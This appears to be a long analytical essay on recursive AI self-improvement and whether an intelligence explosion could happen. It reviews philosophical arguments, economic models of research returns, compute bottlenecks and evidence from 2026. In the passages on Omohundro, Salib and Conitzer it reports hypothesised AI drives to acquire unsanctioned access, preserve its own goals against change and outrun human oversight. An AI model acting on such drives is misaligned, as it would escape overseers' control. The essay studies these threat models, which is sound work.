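He offers two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods, such as copying a brain, can't be extended to produce a more intelligent AI, because a more faithful copy would not be more intelligent. Programming and machine learning can, because developers can nearly always improve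 a program or a training procedure.

The third premise relies on mathematical induction. Let AI₀ be the designers, AI₁ the first machine more intelligent than they are, and δ the gap between the two. If every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, then enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

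The argument depends heavily on that thesis. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. Chalmers also considers the case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Capability then keeps rising but never gets more than about 21% above where it began.

Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't depend on the concept of "intelligence". It needs some ability G such that an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. It also needs a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G does. His example of G is programming. This is the version that matters for narrow systems, because a coding agent could in principle have plenty of G and very little else. He allows that the process could start well below human level, but adds that it isn't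 obvious whether any system less intelligent than people could start it.

Writing the claims out separately shows how few of them anyone can settle by thinking.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI is an intellectual task | Conceptual | The meaning of the words |
| A machine that can out-design its makers can design something better than their best machine | Conceptual | The meaning of "out-design" |
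| People can build such a machine | Empirical | Tests on the whole job of AI research |
| Each gain in ability brings a proportionate gain in design ability | Empirical | Comparing successive improvers from the same starting point |
| The system gets the access and compute it needs, and a reason to use them | Empirical, and partly up to its developers | Permissions, budgets and observed behaviour |
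| Better design ability brings other abilities with it | Empirical | Tests outside the system's domain |

### From knowledge to self-modification

Popular versions of the argument often skip the step where a system that knows how AI works starts changing itself. Stephen Omohundro, the computer scientist who wrote *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), said a fully self-improving system would need a model of its own program, the programming language, the hardware and the logic it reasons with. It would also need to be able to write new code for itself and watch that code run.

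General knowledge of AI research is now easy for an AI system to acquire, because language models learn from text that includes many papers and programs about language models. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, reports an experiment that anyone with a subscription could try. He asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could in its environment, and it did so from that single instruction, with no guidance on method. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, which he attributes mostly to the tiny amount of compute available to an ordinary user.

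Training a model on every paper about neural networks would not give it a description of its own weights. In *Self-Referential Introspection*, Zhang and colleagues compare self-modification with a problem the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s: how a machine could build a copy of itself that is no simpler than the original. His solution combined a machine that builds with a tape that holds a description of the machine. Zhang and colleagues argue that complete self-modification likewise requires a system to recover an adequate description of its own workings, though not necessarily a literal copy of every weight. They find no evidence that current language models can do this.

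A model's inability to read its own weights is an obstacle to editing them directly, but a much smaller obstacle to training a successor. The engineers who build language models can't read the weights either, and they improve the models anyway by changing the data, the training program or the amount of compute and then measuring the result. An AI system could use the same method.

Self-improvement also requires access to the system's own files and to a training program, which depends mostly on permissions. A model confined to a chat window with no tools can't rewrite itself, however much it knows, but a mediocre coding agent with an administrator's password could try. The system also needs enough compute for the experiments and an evaluator to measure which changes helped. Knowledge helps with these requirements. A system that understood computer security well enough might obtain access that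 nobody gave it, but it would need that additional skill and a reason to use it.

### Why a system would do it

Omohundro argues that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to improve itself. An agent picks the actions that best serve its goal, and improving itself makes it better at serving that goal for the rest of its existence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on his blog Self-Aware Systems, he writes that if you want to play good chess, and better algorithms would help you, then you should try to improve your algorithms. Elsewhere on the blog, he writes that a chess robot with access to its own source code would study computer science and compiler design.

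No chess program has tried to rewrite its own code or acquire more computing power. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the positions and moves its designers gave it to search. Rewriting its code is not one of those moves, so the program can't consider it, and more computing power would only let it search the same space more deeply. This seems right about AlphaZero, but it is less convincing for a coding agent, which can open and edit files that may include its own scaffold.

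A subtler objection starts from Omohundro's claim that an agent will also protect its goals from change, since a future self with different goals would pursue the wrong things. He compares this to a person who might refuse to try crack cocaine because they can foresee what they would want afterwards. But an improvement may itself change the agent's goals, and then the supposed drive to improve conflicts with the supposed drive to preserve goals.

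Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, bases his case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) on that conflict. He argues that a capable AI would have the same reasons as people to fear a more capable successor. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how an agent would behave.) Suppose a paper-clip-making AI builds a stronger one. If the successor has a different goal, the two will compete for resources. If the first AI copies its own goal into the successor, and that goal counts only the clips an agent makes itself, they will compete even more directly.

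The original AI could try to train its successor on the same reward, but trained systems often learn something slightly different from what the reward was meant to teach. Salib cites an agent that earned its reward by opening chests. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently come to value keys for their own sake. An AI's successor might also learn a different goal from the one intended, and the AI can't rule this out by inspecting the successor's weights.

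Salib argues that whether an AI system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. He thinks they will probably appear in that order, because most people can understand the danger when someone explains it, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of making an AI share their goals. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off around human level for a while, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

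This argument has several gaps. Chalmers had already suggested that machines might decline to build their successors, and he considers missing or contrary motivation the most likely obstacle to an explosion. But he points out that a single system that greatly values building successors would be enough to cause one if it came first. If it came later, other systems might be able to restrain it. Some changes are also more likely than others to create a conflict between goals. Retraining could well alter what a system values, while giving it a better file-search tool probably would not. Salib accepts that an AI could improve its own hardware at fairly low risk to its goals, but adds that it might have to build a chip factory to do so, which people would be more likely to notice.

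AI systems have shown little sign of reluctance so far. Conitzer's commercial AI trained another model as soon as he asked, although that model was far too weak to threaten it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that models don't yet have preferences about being different. They put little weight on what the models report about themselves.

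The dispute about motive may not matter for narrow systems, because people can tell a system to improve itself, and a system with no view about its successor has no reason to refuse. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its code because it was instructed to. Conitzer lists several start-ups pursuing recursive self-improvement, including one named Recursive, whose website advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Salib writes in a footnote that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own situation to improve AI. He calls that a serious danger but sets it aside, because his argument concerns agents that pursue goals of their own.

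### Whether the gains would keep coming

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by suggesting that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds this far too little evidence. He points out that the example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

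Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim this strong needs unusually good evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead.

The most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad attributes these declines to the problems rather than the researchers. Whoever does the research finds the easy improvements first, so replacing people with machines doesn't make the remaining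 ones easier.

He adds that one slow step can limit the speed of the whole process, which is why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel barely shortened Gemini's training. Physical limits also matter, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Supporters can accept nearly all of this. Chip research is an awkward example for Thorstad, because the doubling continued for four decades despite falling productivity, as companies kept adding people and money. In a self-improvement loop, the product of the research is itself a researcher, so better results add to the effort behind the next round. Whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty depends chiefly on the returns to research, which have to be measured and can't be settled by argument alone.

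Thorstad's last reason comes from a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in performance. In chess and Go, however, performance was measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points a hundred to one, so steady growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chalmers himself says that for any scale on which his argument works, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. We therefore can't say whether intelligence "accelerates" without first choosing a scale. It would be more useful to measure how long each successive system takes to produce the next improvement of a given size.

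Thorstad argues persuasively that Chalmers did not justify the proportionality thesis, though this does not refute it. He also grants that falling productivity may not greatly threaten research that only takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" past what is already known. This matters for narrow systems because a machine doesn't have to be a thousand times as intelligent as its makers for them to lose track of how it works.

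### Whether a single system could do it

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, attacked a different part of the argument in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on a body and surroundings as well as on a brain or program. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably be useless, and a child who grows up without other people doesn't develop ordinary human abilities. Most of what makes a modern engineer effective lies outside the engineer's head, in books, tools and colleagues. On this view, improving a program alone soon stops helping because its surroundings become the limit. Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, yet seems to advance at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown enormously.

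Yudkowsky replied that surroundings aren't enough either, since a chimpanzee raised among people, with the same books within reach, does not become an engineer. Both are probably right, so in practice the strength of Chollet's objection depends on what surroundings the AI has. The objection is strong against a program that improves itself in isolation, but weaker against a coding agent inside an AI company, which has learned from much of what people have written and can use the company's code, experimental results and machines.

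The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection several years earlier in an exchange with Yudkowsky, most of it on a blog they shared in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of ability. Hanson argued that progress mostly consists of many small innovations, which spread as firms copy, buy and sell them. He imagined a company that makes tools for improving its own tools and tells investors that it will soon outgrow the rest of the world economy. Investors would be right to doubt it, he argued, because every firm already uses better tools to make better tools, and none has outgrown the rest of the economy by doing so. To pull far ahead of its rivals, an AI project would have to out-invent all of them combined.

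Yudkowsky answered that the economy had never improved the brains doing the inventing. People have written down better and better ideas for thousands of years, but with much the same brains. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would change the source of the ideas. He also cited human evolution, in which a fairly modest change from the brains of other apes led to cities and spacecraft, without species trading brain improvements with each other.

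Later events have supported Hanson on one point. AI has advanced through large teams, shared methods and huge purchases of chips, and several companies are now pursuing self-improvement at once. He was also right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of knowledge, although models learned it from text instead of having people enter it by hand, as Lenat had tried to do with Cyc. Neither point rules out a speedup in a wider loop of people, companies and models. Hanson's objection applies mainly to the idea that one system could pull far ahead of the world by itself, which is also the kind of self-improvement that outsiders would be most likely to miss.

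### Whether it would be sudden

Someone can accept that an intelligence explosion will eventually happen and still expect plenty of warning. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test for this. He called the transition "slow" if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow transition would be the fastest growth in history, since world output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year.

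His main reason is that weaker versions of a technology usually come first. Developers will probably build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI, then a good one, before they build a superb one. With many groups competing, developers will use each version as soon as it is worth using, so progress will speed up before the strongest system exists. Christiano also disputes the lesson from apes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science, so it is unsurprising that the skill appeared abruptly once selection happened to favour it, whereas AI developers aim at useful skills from the start.

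Yudkowsky has replied that some processes, such as nuclear reactions, do have thresholds, and that regulation and habit may keep AI from changing the economy much until very late. The second point weakens Christiano's test as a warning sign, because world output measures what AI does for customers. Progress confined to AI research could be gradual and visible to the staff of one company while barely appearing in economic statistics.

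### The argument in late 2026

By November 2026, Conitzer was treating recursive self-improvement as something engineers might actually achieve. He writes that it had been an abstract idea for half a century, but that within a few years AI became good enough at programming, mathematics and long stretches of independent work to make it plausible. He adds that AI can carry out many of the steps in building a model, but outsiders have less direct evidence that it could design a significantly better successor on its own.

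Part of the difficulty now is that people mean different things by the term. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event arranged by FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. Its members' proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI wouldn't send probes across the universe, and Conitzer concluded that they had been imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI. If it continued, he thinks it could reach one of three levels. An AI might do what present systems do, only far better, and stay mostly within computers. It might act directly in the physical world, for instance by running factories, while still reasoning in terms that people understand. Or it might think in concepts that people can't grasp, so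 that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Good's argument doesn't establish which of these to expect, and Conitzer knows of nobody who has worked it out. He also describes how people could lose track without any secrecy. They might keep the right to approve each step, find the steps increasingly hard to understand, and still approve them because the AI argues that they are safe. He doubts that people would push back, because experienced judges may already defer to opaque software that labels a defendant high-risk.

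Conitzer uses a game between two players, who might be companies or countries, to examine why anyone would start such a process in spite of these worries. Whoever starts a process gets a benefit of 1, and each process does expected damage d to both players. If the damage from the two processes adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − d, so each player does better by starting whenever d is below 1, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2d, which is negative once d is above one half. At d = 3/4, for example, each gets −1/2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. If d is above 1, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

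The result changes if the damage isn't additive, for instance because the technology either ruins everyone or harms no one, regardless of how many players use it. If d = 3/2, a player who starts alone gets −1/2, so neither player gains by starting first. Once one has started, the other gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by joining in, so both end up using the technology. Conitzer suspects AI companies could reach this outcome out of habit, because each is used to the others pushing ahead.

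## When a self-improvement loop speeds up and when it dies out

In a self-improvement loop, research effort grows, but new ideas also get harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain why countries kept adding researchers without their economies growing any faster.

### The research equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, which doubles whenever the same result takes half as much compute. Let E stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers. Then, with c as a constant,

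growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but most models use a lower value because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort rises.

If the number of researchers never changes, software efficiency A keeps rising while research effort E doesn't, so growth slows. Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means one doubling of effort sustains it through λ/β doublings of efficiency. That ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

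Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through this case. Whenever software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of A = C × A^(λ − β)

where C is another constant. If λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and at exactly 1 it stays steady. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, and the question is whether the larger workforce can produce the next doubling in less time than the last one took.

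### Two loops, worked through

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, β is 1, and the growth rate is constant within each doubling. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1). With r = 1.2, the multiplier is about 1.15, so the second doubling takes 12/1.15, or about 10.4 months. With r = 0.7, the multiplier is about 0.81, so the second doubling takes about 14.8 months.

| Doubling | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 0.7 |
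|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 22.4 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 78 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 624 |

The slowing loop never quite stops. It makes the software 16 times as efficient in under six years, but its twentieth doubling takes more than half a century. How much each doubling time changes depends on β as well as r. If β were 0.5, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling about 7% shorter than the last, instead of 13%.

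The accelerating loop can't go on for ever, because its doubling times add up to only about 93 months, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit into less than eight years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each trip round the loop, from one AI system to the successor it helps to build, takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a limited number of trips fit into that period. Capability then stays finite however large each gain is, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

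In practice the minimum could matter fairly early. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and the tenth doubling in the table takes 3.4 months. Developers could partly avoid this limit by improving a model repeatedly after its main training run.

Efficiency must also have some physical limit, so r has to fall below 1 eventually. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that efficiency can rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten (roughly 20 to 53 doublings) after AI takes over the research.

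A loop with r below 1 could still start with a large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human research, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Progress might then slow down from a pace far above any that human researchers had reached.

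### Measuring r

Thorstad's figure for the falling productivity of chip research comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the best-known study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. The decline doesn't rule out an accelerating loop, because r can still be high. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r for chips was around 5. This didn't lead to runaway progress because the chips weren't doing the research. Chan and colleagues add that Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so adding researchers alone would have achieved less.

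For AI software, researchers usually divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, assuming that both have grown steadily. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than the effort needed to sustain it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues had reached a lower figure for computer chess in 2024. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted the people publishing papers in each field.

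Most of these estimates concern the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use a trained model. The main evidence is how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen, after allowing for better hardware. Combined with three estimates from training, this evidence suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while the number of staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold, which would put r just above 1.

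| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

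Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Much of the uncertainty comes from the efficiency figure. Tadepalli's range for that figure, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, is enough by itself to move r from 0.5 to 2.3.

The estimates of r also have biases that more precise measurement wouldn't remove. Companies were buying far more compute throughout the period, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Chan and colleagues expect this dependence to make the estimates too high for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolds, which would make them too low.

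Small differences in these numbers have large effects. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress then becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, though, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double the pace. (The worked example with r = 1.2 has a milder version of the same problem.) Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months.

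### When research also needs chips

The equation so far counts only thinking as an input to research, but AI researchers also need compute to train models and find out whether their ideas work. If AI labour multiplies while the supply of chips stays fixed, whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

A common assumption is that research effort follows a Cobb–Douglas production function, K^(1 − s) × L^s, where K is compute for experiments, L is labour and s is labour's share of the spending. Extra labour always raises research effort, but less than proportionally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets s at 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. A hundred times as much AI labour would then raise research effort 25-fold. The condition for acceleration becomes s × r > 1, so r would have to exceed about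 1.4.

That share is probably too high for AI companies, which spend heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was only about a third of the cost of training models. If s were a third, r would have to exceed 3, and every central estimate in the table is well below that.

If labour and compute are strict complements, by contrast, each unit of labour needs its own unit of compute, just as each driver needs a lorry. Multiplying the labour by a hundred without adding chips produces nothing extra.

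Between these cases, labour and compute can only partly replace each other, and extra labour speeds up progress until it reaches a ceiling. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a formula of this kind in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. The compute bottleneck would eventually stop the loop from accelerating, but by then progress that used to take a year could take less than a fortnight.

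Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case applies. They collected staff numbers, wages, compute use and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering different years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that would suggest that compute can replace researchers.

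They measured this using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually holds research back. At zero, labour cannot replace compute at all. Their first analysis estimated σ at 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, because smaller ones don't reveal what works at full scale. The relevant quantity is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the same 27 yearly observations gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this view, a loop with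 fixed compute accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

The second result is no more reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this keeps the number of frontier experiments nearly constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. The ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year suggests that research used about nine times as much compute as training.

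Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a researcher can predict a full-scale result from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. AI researchers might get better at making such predictions, which would loosen the compute constraint. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. More efficient software doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets companies train more powerful models, and useful experiments may have to grow with them.

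The direct way to settle this would be to vary the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to use AI agents as the labour, and the cheapest would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Ho and Whitfill also favour experiments, because they consider the existing data much weaker than most people in the debate realise.

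Chips needn't stay fixed, because better models earn more money, which buys more compute and allows more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop could accelerate even if the software loop alone could not. It would be slower, though, because it requires building factories, data centres and power supplies.

### When people still do part of the work

The condition on r also assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the human share limits the benefit, just as the rest of the training run limited what AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could save. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967. Suppose AI takes on 90 days of the work in a 100-day research project and does it 100 times as fast as people. The AI's share takes 0.9 days, but the human share still takes 10, so the project is about nine times as fast. Even if the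 AI's share took no time at all, the project would be only ten times as fast.

A narrow system is especially likely to run into this limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then stalls because the other parts haven't changed.

The human share can shrink, however, and Tadepalli estimates how quickly from METR's measurements of the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Among the tasks METR uses, each doubling of the time horizon brings about 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. If people still did 10% of the work, one doubling would reduce that to 4% and raise Amdahl's ceiling on the speedup from 10 times to 25 times. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, partly because companies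 kept using more compute.

Acceleration therefore depends on AI taking over new kinds of research task fast enough and becoming efficient enough at the tasks it already does. Efficiency can't make up for missing ability. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and says that no number of first-year computer science students could match him. But new abilities without greater efficiency would only spread the same chips over more tasks.

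Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for new abilities and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop a loop that meets both conditions.

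### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher calculation in September 2026, using what companies had disclosed about their own research. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimated that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They took r to be about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The loop would then keep accelerating by itself only if a model 4.5 points better at least doubled research effort. That is an increase of about 15% per point, and one point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

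Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Spread over those points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is too little for the loop to speed up. The true figure may well be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit. But they also think each point has been getting more valuable, so an average over the whole period could understate how strong the loop was by the end. Two of the authors conclude in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, because the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

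METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had begun improving about twice as fast, but outside inputs were rising too, so the estimate doesn't show that the loop had passed the threshold. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that progress can speed up even while each comparable improvement takes more work, if enough work is added.

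### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop altogether. The idea resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if that number is above 1, however few people are ill at the time. For AI research, the corresponding number is

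R = χ × a / h

Here a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The term h is how much harder further progress becomes after the same gain. (Burtsev writes it as σ, which has another meaning here.) Suppose a gain could make later research 30% more productive, half of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 10% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 1.5, and small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

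Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold, but Burtsev's version also includes the delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. Extra money or researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a loop is feeding itself. Just above the threshold, the extra growth is so small at first that it looks like an ordinary good year. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, a small advantage could grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, even with unlimited research capacity.

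A company could also cross the threshold without a better model. If its staff got faster at checking and using AI-written work, χ would rise, which would raise R.

Several laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and an improvement at either also contributes 0.4 at the other through published methods, shared tools or people changing jobs. Their combined R is 1.1. Managers at each laboratory could correctly conclude that their own loop was dying out while the two together were speeding up.

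R can fall again as the easy discoveries run out. Burtsev simulates several cases with values chosen for illustration, because there is no data yet on the real ones. In one, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops back below it well before AI reaches human-level generality. AI still reaches that level in about 13 years, compared with 24 years without feedback.

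## Whether a narrow system can become or build a general one

A self-improvement loop can speed up and still produce only a better chess program. It could lead from a narrow system to a general one in three ways. Training a system in one domain could make it better at others. A system that is good only at AI research could build a general successor. Or many narrow systems could together cover most kinds of work, although none is general.

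### Training on one subject

AlphaZero got better only at board games, however long it trained. It can only choose moves, so it has no way to use any other skill, and its games contain no information about the rest of the world.

A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so training that improves its mathematics also changes those it uses for code and conversation. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had further trained for reasoning. All were strong at mathematics, but in most of them the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design.

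Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies were trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers. That copy also improved at programming, while the fine-tuned copies got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives, and Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's behaviour less than fine-tuning did.

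In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of problems to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning. Their results were much less clear-cut. The table gives scores before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen, imitation (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen, reinforcement (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen, reinforcement (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma, reinforcement (Cheng and colleagues) |
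|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 → 55.9 | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 68.6 | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 42.3 | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The planning scores are a reason to be cautious about the whole literature. The untrained Qwen model scored 10.7 in one study and 54.3 in the other, so the way researchers ran the test changed the score by more than 40 points. Much of the large gain that Huan and colleagues measured may therefore come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. In the later study, the same mathematics training also made Qwen worse at using software tools (from 30.9 to 22.7) and Gemma better (from 43.3 to 52.6).

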